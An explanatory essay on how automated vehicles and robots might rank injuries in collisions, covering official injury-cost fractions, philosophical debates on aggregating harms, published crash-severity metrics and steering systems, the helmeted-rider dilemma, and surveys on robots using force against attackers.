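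Good evidence on what people would pay to avoid injuries of different severity doesn't exist. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains the workaround, which is to rate injuries in QALYs, average the ratings within each MAIS grade and express the result as a fraction of a death. The fractions come from a 2010 study. The federal regulator of trucks and buses still printed the same ones in the FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), even though it took other costs from Blincoe and colleagues' newer report. The two sets of numbers differ most at MAIS 3:

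| Grade | Department of Transportation | Blincoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| MAIS 2 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| MAIS 3 | 0.105 | 0.183 |
| MAIS 4 | 0.266 | 0.304 |
| MAIS 5 | 0.593 | 0.525 |
| Death | 1 | 1 |

At today's value of a statistical life, the official fractions put the cost of a MAIS 3 injury at about $1.5 million and a MAIS 4 injury at about $3.8 million. The value of a statistical life doesn't affect a robot's choice between two injuries, because both fractions are multiplied by it.

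Federal agencies disagree on how to apply the fractions to one person. The U.S. Department of Transportation allows a single fraction for each victim, based on her worst injury, reasoning that people with a MAIS 3 injury usually have other injuries too and that the average already includes them. The FAA uses the same fractions but tells its analysts to add up all the injuries a victim suffers. Three AIS 3 injuries therefore count as 0.105 under the department's rule and 0.315 under the FAA's. A single AIS 4 injury counts as 0.266 under either rule, so the two rules rank these victims in opposite order. The department's reasoning looks sound, and the FAA's method probably counts some injuries twice.

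The department requires one value for everybody, whatever their age or income. If a regulation mainly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, analysts should tell decision-makers but not change the value. Another US agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had found "no sound rationale" for the approach. The commission adopted the guidance in 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, an unofficial summary. If a designer had combined the doubled value with the injury fractions, one child's crushed hand would have counted as much as two adults' crushed hands. The robot would have been ranking people by age, and an inspector who looked only at its table of injuries would not have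 noticed.

The U.S. Department of Transportation warns that its method assumes small risks, such as a one in 10,000 chance of dying, and that a constant value is not appropriate for much larger ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove that small risk has not agreed to certain death for $10 million. The fractions are therefore much better suited to a designer writing a rule for a whole fleet, where small risks are spread over many people, than to the moment on the ramp when one of two identifiable workers is about to be hurt.

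### One severe injury against two serious ones

Suppose a machine must injure either one person at MAIS 4 or two people at MAIS 3, and nobody has any other injuries. Five ways of comparing the outcomes give the following results.

| Method | One person at MAIS 4 | Two people at MAIS 3 | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of grades | 4 | 6 | Two injured |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 18 | Two injured |
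| Department of Transportation fractions | 0.266 | 0.210 | One injured |
| Blincoe and colleagues' fractions | 0.304 | 0.366 | Two injured |
| Worst-off rule | 4 | 3 | One injured |

The sum of grades is the easiest rule to dismiss. AIS grades are ordinal, so a 4 is more severe than a 3, but the numbers don't measure by how much. The association could have numbered the six grades 1, 2, 3, 7, 12 and 20 without changing the order of the injuries. One person's grade 4 injury would then count as 7, while two people's grade 3 injuries would still total 6, and the machine would protect the one person instead of the two. The injuries are the same under either numbering, so the rule's answer depends on the choice of numbers. The worst-off rule avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the grades.

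Squaring the grades doesn't solve the problem. The ISS uses squares because they correlate with deaths among patients who each have several injuries, and nobody fitted them to a choice between patients. Cubing the grades would give 64 for the one person and 54 for the two, which reverses the answer. The two people count for more only if the exponent is below about 2.4.

The methods that add up numbers count two MAIS 3 injuries as worse than one MAIS 4 injury whenever the value for MAIS 4 is less than twice the value for MAIS 3. The ratio of the two values is 1.33 for the grades, 1.78 for their squares, 1.67 for Blincoe and colleagues' fractions and 2.53 for the official fractions. With three people at MAIS 3, all four methods would count the three injuries as worse, and only the worst-off rule would still protect the person at MAIS 4.

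The disagreement between the two sets of fractions is harder to dismiss than the others, since both are proper cardinal scales built from QALYs. Different discount rates don't explain it. The official fractions discount future years of life at 4 per cent a year and Blincoe and colleagues used 3 per cent, but they also published figures for rates from 0 to 7 per cent, and two MAIS 3 injuries come out worse than one MAIS 4 injury at every rate. The same is true if one measures each loss against the victim's own remaining life, as the official fractions do, rather than against an average death. The figures at 4 per cent are then 0.167 for MAIS 3 and 0.281 for MAIS 4. The disagreement seems to come from the underlying estimates of how much health people lose.

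Blincoe and colleagues' estimates deserve somewhat more trust because they draw on reports from recent patients. Still, a designer who programs either ratio into a machine is relying on a number that fell from 2.53 to 1.67 between two studies for the same government. Both ratios are also averages. Crushed hands and broken ribs are both MAIS 3, so the machine would make the same choice whether the two people faced permanent disability or a few painful months.

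### Whether small injuries add up to a grave one

Once injuries have weights that can be added together, enough small ones will outweigh any large one. With the official fractions, 89 minor injuries are worse than one severe injury, and 334 are worse than a death. A car that applied these fractions literally would kill one person to spare 334 others a sprained finger each.

Part of the absurdity comes from the weights. A fraction of 0.003 means that someone with forty years to live loses about six weeks of healthy life to a minor injury. That is far too much for a sprained finger, so the figure must reflect the minority of minor injuries that cause lasting trouble. If a sprain had its own weight of 0.00001, it would take more than 100,000 sprains to outweigh a death. That threshold would be higher, but philosophers disagree about whether there should be one at all.

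The American philosopher John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that harms to different people don't add up. If 334 people each sprain a finger, the worst thing that happens to anybody is a sprained finger, because nobody suffers the total. A person asked to die for the sake of the 334 could fairly reply that none of them has anything comparable at stake. Taurek concluded that if he could save either one stranger or five, he would toss a coin. Anscombe had claimed only that a rescuer who saves the one wrongs nobody, whereas Taurek thought each of the six should have an equal chance.

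Most philosophers find the coin toss hard to accept, and T. M. Scanlon tried to keep Taurek's insight without it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagined Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once means interrupting a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought that we must rescue Jones however many people are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person may object only on her own behalf. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's. But if one person faces death on one side and two face death on the other, the second of the two could object to a principle that gave her presence no weight, so numbers can break a tie.

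This leaves out the cases in between, such as one MAIS 4 injury against two at MAIS 3, where the injuries are unequal but all grave. Alex Voorhoeve proposed a rule for them in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A smaller claim counts only if it is close enough to the largest one, and the claims that count are then added up. A claim is close enough if someone could permissibly save herself from the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Nobody may leave a stranger to die to avoid spraining her own finger, so the 334 sprains count for nothing against a death. Someone may surely save her own hand before a stranger's spleen, so the two MAIS 3 injuries count and the machine has to add them up. The result again depends on whether the ratio is 2.53 or 1.67.

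Those who would add up everything reply, with good reason, that a cut-off of this kind leads to a circle. Enough lost hands outweigh a death, and enough broken fingers outweigh those lost hands, but if broken fingers never count against a death, the death outweighs the fingers. A machine comparing its options two at a time would then have no best option. Voorhoeve avoided the circle by measuring every claim against the gravest one present. With all three options open, the machine ignores the fingers and prevents the lost hands. But the choice between the hands and the fingers can then depend on whether somebody else's life is also at stake. A robot that recalculates twice a second might change course as soon as it could no longer save that life, much as Winfield's robot switched between its two rescues.

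Alastair Norcross added a second argument in the 1990s, that societies already accept a few deaths in exchange for many small conveniences. A lower speed limit would save lives and only slightly lengthen the trips of millions of drivers, yet hardly anyone thinks governments are obliged to impose it. Taurek's supporters can answer that a speed limit gives every driver a small risk and a small benefit, while in a conflict dilemma one person bears the whole loss.

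The reply is weaker against a designer who writes the rule in advance, when nobody knows who will be hurt. But even then, each person can ask which rule she would prefer. In a group of 335 people who don't know which injury they would face, adding up the official fractions gives each person a one in 335 chance of death, while the opposite rule gives each an almost certain sprained finger, which nearly everyone would prefer. So when one injury is far graver than the others, a designer has reason to ignore the small ones, whether or not injuries should be added across people. When injuries are similarly grave, a designer could avoid adding them only by adopting Taurek's view or the strict worst-off rule, and both have consequences that few people accept.

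### A value judgement inside a safety metric

A machine about to collide with someone can only predict the injuries, which the discussion so far has treated as certain. Its predictions come from rough records. In the table that Blincoe and colleagues use to convert police reports into medical grades, about 37 per cent of people whom police recorded as having an incapacitating injury had a minor one or none.

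In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) turned predictions of this kind into a severity score. Their metric evaluates recorded scenes rather than steering a car. It finds the objects that a self-driving car's software failed to detect and penalises a miss more heavily if it could have led to a bad collision. A statistical model predicts the harm to a pedestrian from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. For a collision between vehicles, the metric uses their relative speed and the direction of impact. The researchers then assigned the predictions to fixed bands between 0 and 1.

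| Prediction | Pedestrian | Vehicle collision |
|---|---|---|
| Death at least 50% likely | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Serious injury at least 50% likely | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Less than that | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |

Within a band, the score rises in a straight line with the probability. The probabilities come from accident data, but the edges of the bands do not, and they greatly affect the score. For a car that hits a 40-year-old pedestrian at 50 km/h, the model gives a 5 per cent chance of death and an 80 per cent chance of at least a serious injury, and the score is 0.64. At 65 km/h the chance of death is 28 per cent, but the score rises only to 0.78, because the probability of death has no effect on the score until death becomes more likely than not. With the official fractions instead, and a serious injury treated as MAIS 3, the expected harm would nearly triple, from 0.13 to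 0.36.

At the lower end, Gamerdinger and colleagues treat any chance of serious injury below 50 per cent as a prediction of no harm to the pedestrian. In the same model, the chance is about 34 per cent at 30 km/h, so a collision at that speed counts as no harm despite a substantial risk of serious injury. The software still gives such a collision a score above zero, but in a range the researchers associate with safety or slight damage to the bodywork.

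The bands also treat pedestrians and vehicle occupants differently. A 50 per cent chance of serious injury scores 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for an occupant. The researchers handle pedestrians separately because they have no crumple zone, but the predicted probability already reflects their fragility. Counting it again in the band looks more like a decision that pedestrians deserve extra protection, though the two models may not define a serious injury in quite the same way, which could account for some of the gap. The extra protection may be justified, since pedestrians don't create the danger, but the paper makes no argument about who should bear a risk.

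EPSM combines missed objects by multiplying the worst by 16, the next worst by 4 and all the others by 1, then adding the results. This is a compromise between plain addition and looking only at the worst case. If all the objects in a scene are equally likely to be hit, plain addition treats missing two objects with a severity of 0.3 as equal to missing one with a severity of 0.6. Under EPSM it takes 14 of the lesser misses to equal the greater one, and if only the worst case counted, no number would be enough. Taurek, who rejects adding up harms to different people, and Norcross, who defends it, would both object to 14.

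*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same university, multiplies a system's score by 0.9 if a missed object could have caused a collision with almost no effect, by 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, by 0.5 for a risk of serious ones and by 0 for a probable death. A probable death therefore lowers the score only twice as much as a risk of serious injury and four times as much as a risk of minor injuries. With the official fractions, a death counts about ten times as much as a MAIS 3 injury and more than 300 times as much as a minor one. Volk and colleagues gave a practical reason for their choice, which was that stricter factors would make the final score drop too fast. That reason is sensible for comparing detection software, because a scale on which nearly every system scored close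 to zero would be useless, but it would be a poor reason for a car to hit one person rather than another.

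## A car that steers towards the least severe injury

A car can also use predicted injuries to decide where to steer. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed an "ethical steering control system" that does this, and tested it in simulation. In their scenario, a driverless car is ten metres from a rigid barrier and cannot stop in time. It can hold its course and hit the barrier, which may injure the one or two people on board, or swerve into the next lane and hit up to four pedestrians. It brakes either way. Pickering and Burnham gave everyone equal value, so the system ranks only their injuries.

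### From a collision to a number

Braking over ten metres slows the car from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) to 17.3. The system measures severity for pedestrians by this impact speed, and for the people in the car by how far it predicts the front of the car will crumple. Pickering and Burnham treated the car as a mass on a spring and fitted the spring's stiffness to a detailed computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The car crumples by v√(m/k), where v is the impact speed, m the mass of the loaded car and k the stiffness. With two people on board, this comes to 0.69 metres. The Yaris has 0.59 metres of crumple zone, so the crumpling would reach the passenger compartment.

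The system converts distances and speeds to the same five levels of severity so that it can compare them. It uses fuzzy logic, which allows a value to belong partly to two levels. An impact at 17.3 metres per second belongs about 63 per cent to level 3 and 37 per cent to level 4. Each level has a weight, which is the square of the factorial of its number: 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. The score for hitting one pedestrian at that speed is therefore 0.6255 × 36 + 0.3745 × 576 = 238. The system multiplies the score by the number of people on each path and steers towards the path with the lower total.

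Pickering and Burnham wanted the weights to rise steeply with severity so that the car would avoid the worst collisions. One person at level 5 counts as much as 25 people at level 4 or 400 at level 3. These ratios come from a convenient formula rather than injury data.

### When the car hits the pedestrians

An empty car always takes the barrier, because nobody on board can be hurt. With people on board, Pickering and Burnham published these costs:

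| Speed before braking | Speed at impact | One pedestrian | Barrier, one occupant | Barrier, two occupants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| 16 m/s | 12.5 m/s | 13.4 | 16.0 | 38.0 |
| 20 m/s | 17.3 m/s | 238 | 264 | 390 |

Under Pickering and Burnham's costs, a car travelling at 16 metres per second with one occupant would hit one pedestrian rather than the barrier, and a car with two occupants would hit two pedestrians. They wrote, however, that the car would hit the barrier in both cases.

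The barrier costs at 20 metres per second also look wrong. A second occupant makes the car heavier, so it crumples further and each person should be hurt more badly. The cost per occupant does rise at 16 metres per second, from 16 to 19, but at 20 it falls from 264 to 195. Pickering and Burnham seem to have swapped the percentages for levels 3 and 4. Their formula gives 348 for one occupant and a total of 834 for two. With the published figures, a car carrying two people turns back to the barrier once two pedestrians are in the other lane, but with the corrected figures it would run into three pedestrians to protect its two occupants.

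A larger problem is that the system treats two very different injuries as equally severe. It rates a crash that uses up the whole crumple zone about the same as hitting a pedestrian at 56 km/h. Pickering and Burnham describe crumpling short of that point as low risk for the occupants. But in the British crash data they reproduce, from a small sample of 108 collisions, every pedestrian hit at 50 to 60 km/h was severely injured or killed. At 45 km/h, where the car would crumple by less than half a metre, 78 per cent of pedestrians were severely injured or killed, yet the system steers a car with one occupant into a pedestrian at that speed. Better weights would not fix this, because the system has already equated the two injuries.

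Pickering and Burnham compared their system with a rule they attribute to Kant, under which the car never changes course. Steering reduced the total cost from 1,406 to 1,096 across all the cases with one occupant. But some cases had no pedestrians, and swerving into an empty lane accounts for about 90 per cent of the reduction with one occupant and about 70 per cent with two. The rest of the gain was guaranteed because the researchers scored both rules by the cost that their system minimises.

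### Goodall's three phases

Pickering and Burnham took up the problem after reading a 2016 paper by Noah Goodall, an American transport researcher. Goodall had suggested in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that a car could choose its path by adding up the risks of the possible outcomes, but he doubted that this would be enough.

Goodall was also sceptical of fixed rules. A car that followed Asimov's First Law literally could not brake hard to avoid a crash, because its passengers might suffer whiplash, and it might never leave the driveway. Programmers could add exceptions, but new roads and freak accidents would keep exposing gaps, and somebody would have to decide what is right in each case.

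Minimising cost has the opposite fault, in Goodall's view, because it always gives an answer and some of the answers are repugnant. If the car counts damage in dollars, it hits the cheaper of two vehicles. If it counts injuries, it hits the vehicle with the better safety rating. It could also use facial recognition to estimate how fragile other drivers are. Goodall cites crash statistics in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision, and a woman 28 per cent more likely than a man of similar age. A car with this information would aim for young men, so its ranking of injuries would look much like a ranking of persons.

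He proposed introducing crash ethics in three phases:

- **Agreed rules.** Engineers, lawyers and ethicists publish a few principles, such as preferring injury to death and protecting vulnerable road users first. A safety metric decides between similar injuries. If the rules conflict or don't cover the case, the car brakes and tries to evade.
- **Learning within the rules.** People score simulated and recorded crashes without time pressure, and a neural network learns from the scores. The agreed rules remain as limits.
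- **Explanations.** The car states the reasons for its decision in ordinary language, so that investigators can correct mistakes.

Goodall worried that a network trained on real drivers would learn self-preservation, and that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers inside it. Publishing the rules makes such a preference harder to hide. The ethical steering control system's calculation is public, but the system breaks Goodall's rule about vulnerable road users. A crash-mitigation system from the University of Waterloo in Canada comes closer to following that rule. The engineering institution IMechE reported that it tries to avoid pedestrians before it considers speeds, angles and masses.

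### Newer systems

The most similar later paper, *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025), is about braking rather than steering. It simulates three vehicles in a line, in which the leader brakes suddenly and the middle vehicle can control how hard it brakes. It defines the harm to a vehicle as the square of the speed difference at impact, multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. The lighter vehicle is harmed more, but the two harms always add up to the squared speed difference.

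In 10,000 simulated emergencies, average harm was 33.6 when the middle vehicle braked as hard as it could. It fell to 9.9 with the best constant braking and to 5.6 with a learned strategy backed up by the constant one. In one scenario, the learned strategy sped up briefly before braking, to stay clear of the vehicle behind.

The reduction is large, but minimising the total can move harm onto someone else. Suppose that if the middle vehicle brakes hard, it avoids the leader but is hit from behind at 5 metres per second, for a harm of 25. If it brakes more gently, it hits the leader and is hit from behind, both at 3 metres per second, for a total of 18. The system would brake gently and hit the leader, whose passengers would otherwise have been unhurt. The formula also doesn't account for how many people are in each vehicle.

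*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a crash policy trained on human feedback, which corresponds to Goodall's learning phase. A reward model learns which outcomes people prefer, and the policy learns to score well on it. One version aims to minimise casualties and another prohibits using people as mere instruments. The researchers evaluated the policy on 200 human-annotated collision scenarios. In *SACA* (2025), a language model retrieves similar emergencies from memory and chooses a manoeuvre intended to minimise the loss, taking legal, ethical and emotional considerations into account. A language model can easily produce an explanation, but Goodall's last phase requires one that matches the actual cause of the decision.

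Other researchers apply the same ideas to driving before an emergency arises. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) builds expected collision severity into route planning, and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that cars should anticipate ethical problems in everyday traffic.

### Hitting the rider with the helmet

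Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. One is a woman wearing a helmet, who would have a 20 per cent chance of dying if hit. The other is a man without a helmet, who would have a 33 per cent chance. A controller that minimises expected harm would hit the woman every time. Over 100 such crashes, about 20 people would die, compared with 33 if the car always hit the man.

Goodall's 2014 paper contains this example, and the philosopher Patrick Lin made it widely known. Goodall thanked Lin for reviewing drafts, so it is hard to tell who thought of the example first. Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) took up the crash-optimisation debate from a magazine article Lin had published that spring. The example combines three objections, some stronger than others.

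One objection is that this is unfair to careful people. If the car tossed a coin, the woman would have a 10 per cent chance of dying and the man 16.5 per cent. The controller doubles her risk and removes his because she bought a helmet and he didn't. This objection depends on her having chosen to protect herself. If a lottery had decided who got a helmet, she could still object to being hit, but not to being penalised for being careful.

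Steering towards the least severe injury also gives people an incentive to be careless. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, Lin warned that some riders might leave their helmets at home to avoid becoming targets, and that buyers might avoid brands known for safety. The table gives the woman's chance of dying if the car tosses a coin whenever the two riders are equally protected.

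| | Other rider has no helmet | Other rider has a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| She wears a helmet | 20% | 10% |
| She wears none | 16.5% | 0% |

In this kind of dilemma, she is better off without a helmet, whatever the other rider does. But in an ordinary crash, where the car has no choice of victim, a helmet reduces her risk from 33 to 20 per cent. Since that is a reduction of 13 percentage points, and a helmet adds at most 10 points to her risk in a dilemma, she would have to expect at least 1.3 dilemmas for every ordinary crash before a helmet made her less safe overall. Real dilemmas must be far rarer than that, so a rider who understood the numbers would keep her helmet on. Lin's prediction requires riders to overestimate the danger, which they might do after enough news reports of cars killing people.

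The last objection is that the car deliberately targets someone. Lin wrote that crash optimisation "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm", according to Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*. In Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, he contrasts a driver's bad reflex with a robot car that someone has programmed to hit a particular person. This objection would apply even with a lottery for helmets, and even if riders never learned of the rule. But the comparison with weapons goes too far, because the car's designer, unlike a weapon's designer, would be glad if the rider escaped. The programmer has time to think, which makes her more answerable for the choice than a panicking driver, but it doesn't show that she chose wrongly.

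Goodall's agreed rules don't obviously solve the problem. A car that protected vulnerable road users first would still hit the woman, because the man without a helmet is more vulnerable.

### What it costs to ignore the helmet

A designer could give every motorcyclist the same injury curve, based on the population average. If half of riders wear helmets, the car assigns both riders a 26.5 per cent chance of dying and has to choose between them at random. In 100 crashes, 26 or 27 people would die instead of 20. But the car would no longer steer towards a rider for wearing a helmet, and the rider's age and sex wouldn't affect its choice either.

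Many injury models are already this coarse. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) describes models that predict severe or fatal injuries from just the impact speed, the point of impact and whether the other vehicle is a car or a bicycle.

Averages cause further errors when the alternative isn't another motorcyclist. Suppose the car can hit either a rider or a barrier, and hitting the barrier has a 24 per cent chance of killing the car's only occupant. If the car uses an average risk of death of 26.5 per cent for riders, it always hits the barrier, which causes four extra deaths per 100 crashes when the rider has a helmet. In a country where 90 per cent of riders wear helmets, the average falls to 21.3 per cent and the car always hits the rider, which causes nine extra deaths per 100 crashes when the rider has no helmet.

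A narrower solution is to leave only protective equipment out of the calculation and keep the rest of the car's data about the collision. Between the two riders, this results in the same 6.5 deaths per 100 crashes as using the average. It should result in fewer deaths than the average elsewhere, because the car still uses details such as the angle of impact. But the designer must choose a default, and if the default is that nobody wears a helmet, the car will sometimes crash its own passenger into a barrier to protect a rider who was safer than the passenger. Seat belts and crumple zones are also protective equipment, and a car that ignored them would overestimate the danger to its passengers and swerve into pedestrians more often. Ignoring protective equipment makes sense for personal gear, when the people at risk are otherwise in the same position.

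A committed harm minimiser could instead keep the helmet in the calculation and add the rule's long-run effects. Compared with a coin toss, hitting the helmeted rider saves 0.065 lives per dilemma. Each ordinary crash in which a rider has left her helmet at home because of the rule adds 0.13 deaths. In a country with ten such dilemmas and 100,000 ordinary motorcycle crashes a year, the rule would lose its whole benefit if it led five of those 100,000 riders to go without a helmet. So the incentive objection could still succeed, even though almost no rider has a good reason to take off her helmet.

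But nobody could measure an effect of five riders in 100,000, so the designer would be replacing a reasonable estimate of injury with a guess about behaviour. Under this reply, the woman also has no claim of her own, because the car would go back to hitting her if riders turned out to ignore the rule. It is better to leave helmets out of the calculation, since the lost accuracy matters only in very rare crashes.

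### People who were not part of the danger

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defended minimising harm on contractarian grounds, deriving the rule from what self-interested people would agree to. They thought that because nobody knows what position she will occupy in a future crash, she should treat every position as equally likely. Suppose a car is about to hit a barrier and kill its three passengers, but could swerve into a café and kill one customer instead. Like the warehouse workers who rotate between posts, someone with an equal chance of being any of the four should prefer swerving, because it cuts her risk of dying from 75 to 25 per cent. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning to argue that a just society maximises average welfare.

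The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White replied that this argument would also justify killing healthy people for their organs. In a thought experiment by John Harris, a computer occasionally picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill her and use her organs to save two or more patients. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, so people who reason as Gogoll and Müller recommend should welcome the scheme. Hübner and White thought that both arguments leave out the difference between people already involved in a danger and people who are not, and that a car may minimise harm among those involved but should not endanger the customer at the café.

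Hübner and White offered two ways to decide who is uninvolved, and did not choose between them. The first follows Foot and counts someone as uninvolved if she would stay unharmed as long as the car took no new action. They argued that the algorithm's designer is more like a bystander at a switch, although Foot might have put the car in the position of her tram driver. The second follows Thomson and counts someone as uninvolved if she has good reason to expect safety where she is and has not accepted the risks of traffic.

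Both readings protect the café customer, but they differ on many people on the road. Pickering and Burnham's pedestrians in the next lane are uninvolved under the first reading, because they would be unharmed if the car held its course. They may well be involved under the second, because they are standing in a traffic lane. If the car is already heading for the man without a helmet, under the first reading it may not swerve into the woman. Under the second, it may minimise harm by hitting her, because both riders have accepted the risks of traffic. The distinction therefore doesn't settle whether the car should take helmets into account.

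Gogoll and Müller could reply that self-interested people also care about feeling safe on a pavement, and might agree to protect that feeling. Even so, their assumption of equal chances is doubtful. Someone who never travels by car knows that she will never be the passenger whom swerving saves, much like the worker who is always at the warehouse rack. She has little reason to accept a rule that makes her less safe in order to protect people in cars.

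Hübner and White's objection seems right for the café, and German rules on automated driving include a similar protection. But Hübner and White did not turn it into an exact rule for a car. An absolute ban on endangering uninvolved people would make the car hit five people in its lane rather than accept a 1 per cent chance of bruising someone on the pavement. Their argument is strongest where the stakes are comparable, as when one death would prevent three. For a bruise or a small risk, a designer still has to decide how much danger the car may impose on an uninvolved person to protect others.

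## A robot that uses force on an attacker to protect a victim

A man who is stabbing somebody is the source of the danger, unlike the customer in the café. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) considered whether ordinary robots, such as care robots, cleaning robots and driverless cars, rather than armed police machines, should be able to use force on him. A cleaning robot might spend 99 per cent of its time cleaning and defend somebody once or twice in its lifetime.

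They define robot self-defence as force that a robot uses to protect a person in its care from an immediate physical attack when she cannot safely get away. Force that protects only the robot doesn't count, because its owner can repair or replace it. In the main scenario, the attacker has hold of the victim, the attack is fast and deadly, and she can't stop it, escape or find help. The robot can either use force on the attacker, which may injure him, or leave her to be hurt.

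This scenario is based on the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964. A man stabbed her to death in a crowded residential area over half an hour, while neighbours missed, ignored or misunderstood her cries. However, *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. A robot would therefore help most where nobody else is around, such as in a car park before dawn or a care home at night.

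Instead of using force, the robot could call the police, sound an alarm, flash its lights or get in the way. Cooney and colleagues retell the Genovese case as it might go in 2044. Her driverless car blocks the attacker and raises the alarm, a humanoid caretaker robot pushes him back and holds him until the police take over by remote control, and the building unlocks its door to let her in.

### Why it is not a trolley problem

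In the version of the trolley problem that Cooney and colleagues use, the five people in danger are breaking the rules and the one person who would be hit instead is where she should be. A robot that does nothing therefore spares the person in the right, whereas during a stabbing it would be abandoning a victim who is in the right. The outcome of intervening in a stabbing is also less certain. The harm a heavy vehicle does to a body is well known, but a robot might be too weak to stop an attacker, or might injure him badly with its hard edges.

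Cooney and colleagues add that driverless cars exist, but hardly any driver has ever had to choose whom to run over. No ordinary robot can defend anyone yet, but fights are common. They cite Stein and colleagues, who reported that about 80 per cent of children aged 7 to 15 had seen a fight.

The contrast about who is in the right depends on their version of the story. In Foot's version, the five workmen and the single workman have an equal right to be on the tracks. An attacker differs from all six because he could end the danger by stopping.

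### What people say they would accept

In *Robot Self-defense* (2022), Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues studied Japanese opinion with short animations in which a defender stops an attacker. They varied the defender's body and the amount of force. Cooney and colleagues then extended the comparison to the United States, using the same eight animations, each eight seconds long. An agency recruited 304 people in Japan, and 307 people in the United States took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After excluding people who gave incomplete answers or the same rating to every question, the researchers had 299 Japanese and 249 American participants. Each participant rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions, from 1 to 7.

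| Defender | Attacker | Attack | Defender's response | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Non-lethal | Push | United States |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Non-lethal | Push | United States |
| Driverless car | Human | Non-lethal | Push | United States |
| Human | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Push | No clear difference |
| Humanoid robot | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Push | No clear difference |
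| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Lethal force | United States |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Push | Japan |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Disarm | Japan |

Only the driverless car was rated below the neutral midpoint, and only by the Japanese participants. The car and the robot using lethal force were the least acceptable defenders in both countries, and a robot that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker was the most acceptable. The Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot, but the Americans had no significant preference. Across all eight animations together, the two countries' ratings did not differ significantly.

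When the attack was lethal, both groups preferred a robot that pushed the attacker to one that used lethal force, so they apparently wanted the robot to use no more force than it needed. The Japanese participants also accepted the same push more readily against a lethal attack than against a non-lethal one, which suggests that they weighed the force against the harm it prevented. The American participants' ratings of the push did not differ significantly between the two kinds of attack.

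The American sample was younger and 69 per cent male, compared with 48 per cent in Japan, and Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to be more in favour of firearms and force. Some of the difference between the countries may therefore be due to the age and sex of the participants. A bigger limitation is that in every animation the attacker is obvious and the defender stops him, so the ratings give little evidence of whether people would accept a robot that sometimes hurts the wrong person.

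Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a less clear-cut situation, in which a delivery robot comes across violence on the street. In two online experiments, they varied whether the violence was verbal or physical, whether civilians or police were responsible, and whether the robot was wheeled or humanoid. They asked 80 people about the decision to intervene and 100 about how to intervene. Participants agreed more with intervention by a human than by a robot, even though they often thought the robot would be more effective. They preferred certain strategies, such as filming.

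Filming injures nobody and may deter some attackers, but it can't physically stop a stabbing. Seassau and colleagues also argued that violence by police needs separate treatment. A robot that sees an officer pinning a man to the ground can't easily tell a lawful arrest from an assault, and calling the police may not help.

### Necessity, proportionality and liability

Cooney and colleagues concluded that a robot may use force if the threat is under way or imminent, no milder response would deal with it, intervening would probably cause less harm than doing nothing, and the robot is good enough at judging the situation and stopping the attack. Philosophers of self-defence usually ask instead whether the force is necessary and proportionate, and whether the person it injures is liable to be harmed.

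Force is necessary only if no less harmful means would protect the victim, so Kamm's rescuer may not kill a murderer whom she could stop with a shot to the leg. This requirement is stricter for a robot than for a human. A human rescuer may have to strike the attacker because standing in his way could get her killed, whereas a robot can stand in his way and let itself be stabbed. Cooney and colleagues' definition is also stricter than the law in 28 American states, where people need not retreat before defending themselves in a place where they are lawfully present.

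Judging whether force is proportionate requires ranking the injury to the attacker against the injury that the force prevents. The ranking must show how much worse one injury is than another, not just which is worse, because a defender is sometimes permitted to do more harm than she prevents. Most people think that a victim may kill a man who would otherwise sever her spinal cord, although death is the worse injury, but hardly anyone thinks that she may break his arm to avoid a slap.

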